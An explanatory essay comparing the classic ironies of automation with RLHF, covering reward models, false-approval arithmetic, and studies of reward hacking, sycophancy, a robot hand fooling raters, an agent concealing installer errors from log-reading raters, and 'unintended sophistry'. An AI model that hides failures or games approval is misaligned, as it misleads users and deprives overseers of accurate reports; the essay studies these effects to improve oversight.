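# How training AI on human approval differs from the classic ironies of automation

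## The ironies of automation and how preference training works

The ironies of automation are problems that appear when people stop doing a task themselves and start supervising a machine that does it. The name comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper on industrial process control and aircraft flight decks. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that automating a process can increase the difficulties with its human operator that the designers had hoped to remove.

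Developers use preference training to adjust a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, so that its outputs score higher on human ratings or on a statistical model of those ratings. The main form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Like the operators of automated systems, the people who rate the outputs supervise a machine, judging whether what it produces is good. But an operator who judges that a controller is working properly leaves it unchanged, whereas developers use the raters' judgements, including favourable ones, to change the model.

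### The operator's leftover tasks

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to remove them from the system. But Bainbridge wrote that the operator still keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are mostly checking that the automatic system runs correctly and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it does not.

Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without use. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. A beginner overcorrects, and the output swings around the target. An operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often and come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what follows. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated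 plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more than ordinary skill and have no time to get a feel for the state of the plant. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to do this.

Citing N. H. Mackworth's vigilance studies, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for rare faults, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Operators also do not closely watch a system that has run well for a long time, a tendency later examined in experiments on complacency. The traditional countermeasure of making operators keep a log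 does little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge points out that a plant installs a computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to check that it is controlling the process well. If engineers can specify a decision fully, the computer will make it faster than a person could, using more variables and more exact criteria, so nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge in general terms whether its decisions look "acceptable". But if the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for choosing which decisions to accept. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

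Much of her advice is about supporting the operator with a short period of hands-on control in each shift, practice on simulators, and alarms, including alarms on the alarms if necessary. She also wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously, partly because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it. Where a person has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them using methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if another way would be more efficient.

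### What the vigilance-based account takes for granted

A person may miss a fault because their skill has faded, their attention has drifted, or a long record of good service has led them to trust the system and expect no errors. These explanations form the vigilance-based account, which attributes the missed fault to the state of the person.

Writers on AI have mostly kept this account. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a shift from supervising automated processes to evaluating AI-generated work, along with concerns that users think less critically and accept wrong recommendations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the irony to people who oversee AI agents and summarizes it as "Oversight degrades the overseer." *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) also emphasizes features of the machine, such as its complexity, opacity and uneven reliability. Those features make any machine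 hard to monitor, but they don't depend on who is monitoring it.

The number of faults of a given kind that get past a watcher depends on how often the machine produces them and how likely the watcher is to miss them. The vigilance-based account is about the second factor. It assumes that the mix of faults is settled by causes such as worn valves, bad sensors or programming mistakes, which have no connection with what the watcher is able to notice. This assumption is so natural for a chemical plant, where valves do not stick more often in the places operators do not look, that there was no need to state it.

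The "impossible task" fits the account less neatly. Even a fresh, well-practised and suspicious operator could not check a computer that decides better and faster than any person. The 1983 paper therefore already described a problem that alertness could not solve, similar to that of a rater judging an answer on a subject the rater does not know. But that computer's mistakes are not a product of what earlier operators found acceptable, whereas a language model's mistakes may be a product of what raters found acceptable, because of how developers train it.

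### Preference training, step by step

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI described the pipeline they used to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better. A statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still treats that pipeline as standard.

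The first stage trained GPT-3, which had already learned to continue text from the internet, to imitate answers that people had written to about 13,000 prompts. Writing good answers is slow and expensive, and for qualities like tone or helpfulness there may be no single right answer to imitate. Comparing answers is much easier than writing them, so the remaining stages rely on comparisons.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They had not written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what the user wanted. The researchers asked them to prioritize helpfulness during training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

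**Reward model.** Next comes a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Developers fit it so that differences between rewards predict the raters' choices. If answers *a* and *b* to the same prompt have rewards r(a) and r(b), the usual formula, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, is

P(rater prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

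Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted the choices of raters in their training data 72% of the time, and those of raters left out of it 70% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the raters agreed with each other, so the reward models did quite well as a stand-in for one more rater.

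In the last stage, optimisation, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The 31,000 prompts for this stage had no human labels, so people's judgements entered only through the reward model. Each exercise ended once the answer had its score, so the procedure had no equivalent of a user who follows a piece of advice and finds out a week later that it was wrong.

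Left to itself, the algorithm would chase the reward into strange territory, and developers therefore add a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to the resulting problem, which PPO approximates:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / τ)

The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty. If two answers were equally likely before training and the reward model scores one higher by τ, that answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other. With a lead of 3τ, it ends up about 20 times as likely. This is selection in a fairly literal sense, since training makes high-scoring outputs more common and low-scoring ones rarer. Truth enters the formula only in so far as it raises the reward.

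Developers have varied each part of this pipeline. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, though Liu and colleagues derive it from the same objective. Best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged, generates several answers and gives the user the one with the highest reward. Some developers replace human raters with another AI model. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use automatic checkers, such as a program that runs the proposed solution, so the reward is closer to a measure of correctness than of approval. Liu and colleagues regard these checkers as a complement to human feedback, because they work only where a machine can verify the answer and don't measure helpfulness or tone.

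### Correctness, approval and the prediction of approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are often confused. R\* is real correctness, judged in practice by experts without a time limit or by a thorough set of tests. R^human is approval, the judgment of an individual person with limited time. R^train is the reward used in training, normally a reward model's prediction of approval. For a computer program, R\* is whether it works on every input, R^human is whether a reviewer with ten minutes believes it works, and R^train is the score a reward model gives it.

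Preference training can go wrong in two ways. First, the reward model can mispredict what raters would say, and optimisation may then find outputs that score well but that any person would reject on sight. This is a familiar form of reward hacking, which means raising a measured reward without performing better at the intended task. Second, raters can be mistaken about what is correct, and a reward model that predicts their approval perfectly will pass the mistake on. More ratings help with the reward model's mispredictions but not with errors that the raters share.

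This second gap is easy to miss in the usual mathematics. In one common extension of the formula above, each rater has a reliability number β, which multiplies the difference in rewards. A careless rater has a small β and chooses almost at random, while a careful one has a large β. As long as β is above zero, the answer with the higher reward wins more than half the time, and enough votes will reveal the right order. Like the vigilance-based account, this model treats raters' errors as lapses unrelated to the content of what they judge, so it leaves out the possibility that raters are fooled. If most of them overlook the same flaw, the vote settles on the wrong order, and the fitted reward describes what raters like rather than what is good.

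None of this means that approval and correctness usually diverge. Ouyang and colleagues report that on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The comparison includes the effects of training on human-written demonstrations as well as reinforcement learning. The contractors marked the fabrications, so the figures include only those they spotted, although fabrications are easier to spot than most errors when the source text is in the prompt.

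### Counting a rater's mistakes

Measuring whether people are getting worse at catching errors requires an independent record of which outputs were wrong. Suppose a rater judges 100 outputs that someone has already determined to be correct or incorrect.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Output is wrong | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

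The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the rater accepts, here 70%. The false-approval rate, which papers usually call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the rater accepts, here 16 of 40, or 40%. It differs from the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is 16 of 70, or 23%.

A rise in the approval rate proves little by itself. If the model improves until 80 of its 100 outputs are correct, and the rater judges exactly as before, the approval rate rises to 80% while the rater still approves 40% of the incorrect outputs.

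The false-approval rate can itself rise for two reasons, and signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, separates them. Several researchers have brought it to the supervision of AI. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) did so in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats monitoring as a search for signals of trouble. Sensitivity is how well a judge tells right from wrong. Response bias is how readily the judge says "correct", whatever the merits. The standard measure of sensitivity, written d′, appears in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), where the task is to sort hazardous scenes from safe ones. Adapted to the table, it is

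d′ = Z(share of correct outputs accepted) − Z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

Z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For this rater d′ is Z(0.90) − Z(0.40), or about 1.5; a rater who guessed would score 0. One measure of response bias is the criterion c, which is the average of the same two Z values with its sign reversed. Here c is about −0.5, and the minus sign means the rater leans towards accepting. Some papers, including *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), count "reject" as the positive response, which leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c.

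If the false-approval rate rises to 60%, the rater accepts 24 of the 40 wrong outputs. If the rater has only become more lenient, about 58 of the 60 correct outputs also get through, d′ stays near 1.5, and overall approval jumps to 82%. If the rater's sensitivity has dropped with no change in leniency, only about 47 of the correct outputs get through, d′ falls to about 0.5, and overall approval is 71%, almost exactly where it began. Tracking approval alone would therefore miss the drop in sensitivity, which is the more serious change.

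This distinction has been useful in research on AI advice. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a system that offers a recommendation can change how much evidence an analyst requires before deciding, and overall performance figures may not reveal the change. Chen and colleagues gave AI judges the same recommendations with increasingly long accounts of the checking each one had supposedly received. As the accounts grew longer, the most susceptible judge went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, while the five judges together still caught at least 99% of the errors. The longer accounts changed the judges' bias but hardly affected their ability to find errors. However, the evidence against each wrong recommendation was always visible, so the experiment did not test errors that are hard to see.

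On the vigilance-based account, trust would probably show up as leniency, and fatigue or lost practice as lower sensitivity (d′). But d′ depends on both the judge and the outputs, because it measures how different right and wrong outputs look to that judge. The same person on the same afternoon would score lower on a batch of wrong answers that happened to resemble correct ones. Sensitivity may therefore fall because the judge has changed or because the outputs have.

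In the classic ironies of automation, people miss a machine's faults because their attention, skill or expectations have failed, but the faults don't depend on who is watching. Preference training makes outputs more common because raters accept them, so it may leave behind more of the errors that even alert, practised and suspicious raters cannot see.

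## Theory: what selecting for approval does to errors

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions. Fifty answers are correct, 30 are obviously wrong, and 20 contain a subtle error, one that a given rater usually misses with the time and tools available. The rater approves 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 70% of the subtly wrong ones. The rater therefore approves 3 obviously wrong answers and 14 subtly wrong ones, or 17 of the 50 wrong answers, a false-approval rate of 34%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how differently inattention and training can affect that rate.

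### The same rate from different causes

If the rater gets tired and starts approving 30% of the obvious errors, 9 of them get through instead of 3, and the false-approval rate rises to 23 in 50, or 46%. The model's answers have not changed, and the vigilance-based account predicts this kind of rise.

Now suppose the rater stays rested and the model is trained instead. A simple stand-in for preference training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by the rater's chance of approving it. (This is the exponential formula for the exact solution, with reward/τ equal to the logarithm of that chance.) Suppose also that the model can't learn to answer more questions correctly, so training can only change which wrong answers it gives. The obvious errors get a weight of 30 × 0.1 = 3 and the subtle ones 20 × 0.7 = 14. Dividing the 50 wrong answers in that ratio gives about 9 obvious errors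 and 41 subtle ones. The rater, judging exactly as before, now accepts about 59% of the wrong answers.

If the model can improve, the weights apply to all its answers. Correct answers, obvious errors and subtle errors then occur in the ratio 45 to 3 to 14, or about 73, 5 and 23 of the 100. The rater accepts about 16 of the 27 wrong answers, again 59%.

| | Correct | Obviously wrong | Subtly wrong | Wrong answers accepted | False-approval rate |
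|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 30 | 20 | 17 | 34% |
| Tired rater | 50 | 30 | 20 | 23 | 46% |
| Training, correctness stuck | 50 | 9 | 41 | 30 | 59% |
| Training, correctness improves | 73 | 5 | 23 | 16 | 59% |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

Both trained models have the same false-approval rate because their wrong answers have the same mix of obvious and subtle errors. But compared with before training, the stuck model would leave someone relying on the rater with nearly twice as many undetected errors, and the improved model with slightly fewer. The rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so a study also has to report how many outputs were correct. Wen and colleagues did so, reporting that false approval rose without a gain in correctness, though others dispute this result.

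A drop in the rater's sensitivity does not show whether the rater has changed. Sensitivity starts at a d′ of about 1.7 and falls to 1.4 when the rater is tired, but it also falls to 1.0 for both trained models, where the rater is unchanged.

If correctness can improve, ten training passes leave about 97 correct answers and 3 subtly wrong ones. The false-approval rate rises to 70%, the highest it can reach in this example, even though few errors remain. Selecting for approval reduces errors here, as developers hope, because the rater approves 90% of correct answers but only 70% of subtly wrong ones.

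Suppose instead that the subtly wrong answers read a little more smoothly than the correct ones and the rater approves 95% of them. After ten passes about 41 of the 100 answers are subtly wrong, and after twenty passes more than half are. So it matters a lot whether some kind of error gets more approval than the correct answers the model can give, since raters' failure to catch errors is not enough by itself to make them multiply.

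### Selection amplifies what is already there

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved the general rule behind this arithmetic. Under the exponential formula, each output has a weight, e^(reward/τ), that training multiplies into its probability. For any feature that an output either has or lacks, the change in how common it is equals

p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

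where p is the feature's frequency before training, m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of outputs with and without it, and Z is the average weight of all outputs. For the subtle errors in the example, p is 0.2, m₁ is 0.7, m₀ is 0.6 and Z is 0.62, which gives a rise of 2.6 points, from 20 to 22.6. After that first pass most of the other answers are correct ones, and the average weight of the competition is 0.85. The next pass therefore makes subtle errors rarer. They gain ground only while the alternatives are worse at winning approval.

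The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when a feature is almost absent or almost universal, so selection has little effect on an error the model rarely makes. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias but does not create it. The bias has to come from the reward, and in preference training the reward comes from people's comparisons.

The researchers tested the rule on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when it is false. For each factual question in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Under best-of-N sampling, a larger N produced more agreement on those questions and less on the others, where the reward model favoured correction.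 The experiment measured reward models rather than the raters themselves, and the theory assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation.

### Two early versions of the worry

The problem first showed up in a task without language. In 2017 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray described a simulated robot hand that learned from people's comparisons of short video clips. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

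This could happen even with alert, careful evaluators, because a flat image contains little information about depth and training produced a position that exploited this. The repair changed what the evaluators could see and had little to do with their alertness.

Christiano made a broader argument in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly and badly for goals they cannot. For example, it is much easier to measure whether someone has been persuaded than whether they now understand the truth. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so he expected systems to get better at the measurable goals faster than at the goals those measures stand for. He described this as a gradual loss of human control over where society is heading. His argument is informal, and he does not specify when the measurable goal and the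 real one will diverge.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the robot-hand problem mathematically. An agent acts over several steps and sees everything relevant, while the rater sees only some evidence of what happened, such as a log file. To compare two runs, the rater forms a belief about what happened in each and estimates how good it was. The rater's choices include some random noise and follow the same kind of formula as in ordinary preference training.

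The training software, however, treats the rater as having seen everything. If the rater prefers run A to run B, the software assigns the higher value to everything that happened in A, including events the rater never saw. It therefore learns the value the rater believes a run had, not its true value. Let a policy π be the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, J(π) the average true value it achieves, and J_obs(π) the average value the rater believes it achieves. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, training counts a policy as best if it maximises J_obs, whether or not it maximises J.

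They then define two kinds of mistake. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which the rater overrates it, or zero if the rater does not. Its underestimation error is the amount by which the rater underrates it, or zero. E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these errors over everything the policy does. Compared with a reference policy, which in the main result is the truly best one, a policy shows

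- *deceptive inflation* if E⁺ is higher and J_obs is also higher, so that it looks better while raters overrate it more;
- *overjustification* if E⁻ is lower but J is lower too, so that it corrects raters' unduly low opinion of it at a cost in real value.

Under their Theorem 4.5, a policy that looks best without being truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best policy that does not look best. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence and that training reaches the best-looking policy, which real training only approximates.

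The proof takes a few lines. For any policy,

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

because the gap between how good something looks and how good it is consists entirely of the rater's mistakes. The best-looking policy looks at least as good as the truly best one and is really worse, so its gap is larger. Either its E⁺ must then be higher or its E⁻ lower.

The same calculation applies to the 100 answers, with approval in place of looks and correctness in place of value. Before training, the rater approves 62 answers, and 50 of the 100 are correct. The difference of 12 is the 17 wrong answers approved minus the 5 correct answers rejected. If training leaves correctness unchanged, the difference grows to about 25, all of it from wrong answers approved. If correctness improves, the difference shrinks to about 9.

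The theorem compares the trained policy with an ideal one, which developers usually cannot do. Experimenters can compare a model before and after training, but the lemma behind the theorem covers that comparison only if the trained model looks better and is actually worse. If training makes the model both look better and be better, raters may form fewer false impressions than before. The theorem also does not quantify either error, so it cannot be used to predict whether a false-approval rate will rise or by how much.

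### An installer that hides its failures

The paper's main example is an agent that has to install graphics-card drivers and then CUDA, a software package that depends on them. The rater sees only the log. If the agent tries to install CUDA normally and fails, the log shows an error message. The agent can instead add an instruction that discards error messages. A successful installation appears in the log either way.

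Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and hiding the failure adds a penalty r, because the user dislikes not knowing. If the log shows the driver installation and nothing after it, the rater cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install CUDA. The probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure is p_H.

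If r = 1 and the installation has a 50% chance of succeeding, an honest attempt is worth 3.5 points on average, and the rater values it correctly because the log shows every outcome. Hiding errors is worth 3 points on average. But the rater, who thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt, values a silent log at −2, compared with −4 for a log with an error message. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5 points, so training will favour it.

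In general, hiding errors looks better to the rater whenever p_H is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1 the threshold is 83%, so even a rater who thinks four out of five silent logs conceal a failure will reward concealment, because the alternative is a certain failure. In simulations with an artificial rater, Lang and colleagues found the learned behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted.

More suspicious raters do not always produce better agents. If the CUDA installation has less than a one-in-three chance of working, the best policy is to install the drivers and stop. But a rater whose suspicion is above the threshold marks the resulting silent log down so heavily that training favours a visible attempt that will probably fail, an error called overjustification. In a second example, a successful package installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log, which the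 user does not want. Raters who doubt that silence means success get the long log, while raters who are too trusting get an agent that never tries to install the package, because they assume that it did. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the long log, raters are too trusting if they believe that silence indicates success more than 30% of the time.

Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that overjustification is partly a hopeful force, because training that rewards looking good also rewards informing raters about good work they would otherwise miss. This is one reason to doubt that selecting for approval must always make people's judgements worse.

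### When the problem disappears

Lang and colleagues also prove that the problem vanishes, with J_obs equal to J, for a rater who knows the policy exactly, knows how the environment behaves, and updates beliefs perfectly on the evidence. Such a rater may overrate some runs and underrate others, but the mistakes cancel on average. Even without observing anything, this rater could give the right average score by working out how well the policy tends to do. In the installer example, a rater who knew that the agent always hides its errors would read a silent log as a failure every time, so the agent would no longer benefit from hiding them.

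The paper calls this case unrealistic. Raters usually judge outputs while training is still changing the model, and their beliefs affect what it becomes. Filan pointed out that raters who strongly expect deception will get overjustification, and raters who hardly expect it will get deception. Correct beliefs would have to match the policy they produce.

Developers might instead tell the training software what raters cannot see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small versions of their examples, assuming that the rater's beliefs were known exactly. This method found the best policy in three, while ordinary training had found it in none, although they attribute one of the three to luck. In the installer example, the comparisons cannot show how much the user minds hidden errors after a *successful* installation, because the logs look identical, and more comparisons from the same logs would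 not supply that information.

The raters in this model consider all the evidence they have, and they err only because of noise and missing information. They are never tired, bored or out of practice. Lang and colleagues call their assumption about how raters choose optimistic, and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. Unlike the errors in the vigilance-based account, the errors in this model would remain if every rater were fully alert.

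It is less clear how well the model describes someone reading an essay or a proof, where every word is visible but the errors are hard to see. Emmons said that he had such cases in mind, since a system that can compute more than a person in effect sees facts that the person cannot. But he added that the paper proves nothing precise about limited reasoning, so extending the model to these cases is a plausible analogy. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on ratings that people give before they know how an answer worked out for them, identifies another limit. Lang and colleagues consider value only within the interaction, so their model leaves out what happens when a user later acts on a false impression.

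### Why no intent is needed

Deceptive inflation does not require a plan to deceive, although the word "deceptive" suggests one. Its definition refers only to the policy's results and the rater's errors, and Emmons told Filan that leaving out the agent's mental processes was deliberate. Behaviour found by trial and error therefore counts if it gives people less accurate beliefs and earns a higher score as a result.

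Filan asked whether the definition should depend on how badly a person forms beliefs. Emmons gave the example of a robot that opens a refrigerator door, after which a confused person concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. It seems odd to call the robot deceptive. Emmons answered that the definition fits ordinary usage best when the behaviour results from an optimisation process. A robot may open a refrigerator for all sorts of reasons, but if doing so reliably earned a thumbs-up, training would make the robot do it more often, and the false belief would then be part of the reason for the behaviour.

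The calculation in the worked example also uses only the frequency of each kind of answer and its chance of approval, and their product is larger for errors that look right. The calculation includes nothing about what the model knows. The model need not represent the rater or be able to tell its subtle errors from its correct answers. Models may also deceive for other reasons. Lang and colleagues mention the hypothesis of deceptive alignment, in which a system acts as its developers wish while planning to take over later. That hypothesis requires much more of the system, and the argument about approval does not depend on it.

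### Over-optimising the reward model

A larger body of research examines errors in the reward model's predictions of what raters would approve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models on nine-tenths of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

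The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the score from the smaller reward model kept going up. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. For best-of-N sampling the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β log d)

with constants α and β that depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues had fitted this formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold scores, though below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

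The effect also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train directly on comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows how true reward can fall, using a numerical example with a handful of possible outputs, in which the proxy reward overrates two rare and bad ones. As optimisation gets stronger, the average true reward climbs from 0.31 to about 0.67, then drops to 0.40 as the overrated outputs come to dominate.

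*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calculates how far optimisation can safely go with a given amount of data. In its model, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and risks making things worse. Collecting more data helps only slowly, because doubling the data-limited gain requires raising the number of comparisons to about the fourth power. The formula closely fitted experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Fresh feedback also helps, but each round of retraining the reward model brings a smaller gain than the last, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

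These curves don't show whether people become easier to fool. The gold model both stands in for the rater and defines what is good, so the simulated rater is never wrong. When the gold score falls, the simulated rater is rating the outputs lower, and real raters shown the same outputs would presumably notice the decline. In the worked example, by contrast, the rater can be wrong, and there is no reward model to mispredict approval. The false-approval rate rises anyway because the rater's own approval is the target. Better reward models would bring real training closer to that example, since only the raters' own mistakes would remain.

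Lapses of attention can also become part of the training target. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters' state while they work can bias the reward model, and that shared working conditions may push many raters in the same direction. Checking whether raters agree would then miss the problem. If the tired rater from the example, who approves 30% of obvious errors, supplies the approvals for one training pass in which correctness can improve, the model ends up with about 13 obvious errors per 100 answers, compared with 5 if the rested rater had supplied them. A power plant operator's tiredness lasts until the end of the shift, but the effects of a rater's tiredness can persist in the model. The two explanations of missed errors therefore partly overlap in practice.

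### Was classic automation really indifferent?

Older automation could also hide faults from the people watching it, so its contrast with preference training is not absolute. Bainbridge observed that automatic control can "camouflage" a system failure by "controlling against the variable changes", so that no trend shows until the process is beyond control. If a tank develops a slow leak, a level controller lets in more liquid to keep the level steady, and an operator watching the level sees nothing unusual until the inlet valve is fully open and the level starts to drop. Bainbridge therefore wanted the automatic system itself to monitor for unusual variable movement. She also warned against copying the "graceful degradation" that engineers admired in human performance, because it can make failure hard to monitor.

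A 1983 control loop could already systematically make faults harder to see, but this was a by-product of keeping the level steady. The controller would have behaved the same way if the operator had been watching the inlet valve or had been absent. Nobody adjusted it according to whether the operator was satisfied, and a gauge on the valve would have exposed the leak without causing the controller to hide it somewhere else.

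Software testing comes closer to selection. In *Software Testing Techniques* (1990), Boris Beizer wrote that any method of finding bugs leaves behind subtler bugs it cannot find, which he called the pesticide paradox. Engineers fix the faults they notice, so the faults that survive are disproportionately ones that are hard to notice. The same must be true, to some extent, of chemical plants and aircraft, which engineers have improved over decades in response to reported failures.

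Suppose a tester with the rater's abilities checks the 50 wrong outputs in the worked example, and engineers remove every error the tester catches. Three obvious errors and 14 subtle ones remain. If the tester then judges those 17 afresh, about 10 get through again, or 59%, the same rate that one pass of preference training produced. A rising false-approval rate is therefore not peculiar to training on approval, since any process that removes the errors people notice will make the remaining ones harder to spot on average.

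Testing reduced the subtle errors from 20 to 14, and it could have added to them only if a repair accidentally introduced a new bug. But when correctness did not improve, training increased them from 20 to 41, because the model still had to answer the questions and replaced obvious errors with answers more likely to pass. Beizer's metaphor suits training better than software testing, because bugs that survive a test don't multiply the way insects that survive a pesticide do.

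Preference training also repeats the process far more often than testers can, because a reward model replaces human raters on thousands of prompts. It also adjusts the model without anyone needing to understand the fault. An engineer who finds a bug usually looks for its cause, and fixing the cause may remove related bugs that nobody had noticed. In preference training, a low score for a wrong answer makes similar answers rarer. But if raters like a better-disguised answer with the same underlying mistake as much as a correct one, it satisfies the training objective equally well.

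What people notice shapes both kinds of system, since debugging classic automation removes its visible faults. The difference is that classic automation hides faults as a by-product of control, while preference training repeatedly optimises for approval itself. Once training ends, though, a language model no more seeks its user's approval than a valve does. The selection reflects what earlier raters approved, so how hard the model's errors are for a new user to see depends on how closely that user's blind spots resemble the raters'.

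## The main experiment on false approval, and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether preference training makes people accept more wrong outputs. They trained small language models with RLHF and paid people to judge outputs from before and after the training. People approved more of the outputs from after training, including many more of the wrong ones, although the models were correct about as often as before. The researchers called this effect unintended sophistry, meaning that a model gets better at convincing people it is right when it is wrong, without its developers intending it. They published the study at ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference. In 2026, three researchers who had examined the training code published a critique in the conference's blog track, blaming faults in the code for much of the effect.

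### Two tasks with known answers

For reading comprehension, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The answer key comes from three to five people who worked without a time limit. The researchers reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick one and write an argument for it.

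The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of hard algorithmic exercises. Each problem has unit tests, 34 on average, which run a program on an input and compare its output with the correct one. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

The models had about 7 billion parameters, small even in 2024. The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 examples of answers with arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder-7B to imitate 2,148 correct programs. These were the "before" models. The researchers then used PPO to optimise them against a reward on 8,525 reading questions and 2,165 programming problems, which produced the "after" models.

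The reading model went through this last stage twice, with a different reward each time. In one run, the reward came from a task-specific reward model trained on human judgements of answers to QuALITY questions. The judgements covered arguments written by people and by GPT-4, and the judges had no time limit. In the other run, it came from a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a prompt to two models and say which response is better.

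For programming there were not enough human judgements to fit a reward model, so the researchers wrote a rule to imitate human evaluators. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 tests each to check programs, nearly all of them simple. The rule therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem, the two that the "before" model passed most often. The rule imitated the evaluators well. Its results correlated with the real evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between the evaluators themselves and only 0.49 between true correctness and their verdicts.

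### The evaluators and their pay

The researchers hired 45 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to judge the reading answers, and 20 people, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering, to judge the programs. Each person did ten practice items, and the researchers then dropped those who did badly, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued and some who seemed to submit ChatGPT's verdicts. That left 35 reading evaluators, all native English speakers, and 10 programmers with Python experience.

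Evaluators on the reading task had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the passage on the screen. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, so they could not read most of it. Programmers had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. All evaluators answered on a five-point scale from certainly wrong to certainly right. Wen and colleagues counted only the top two points as approval, so "unsure" counted as not approving.

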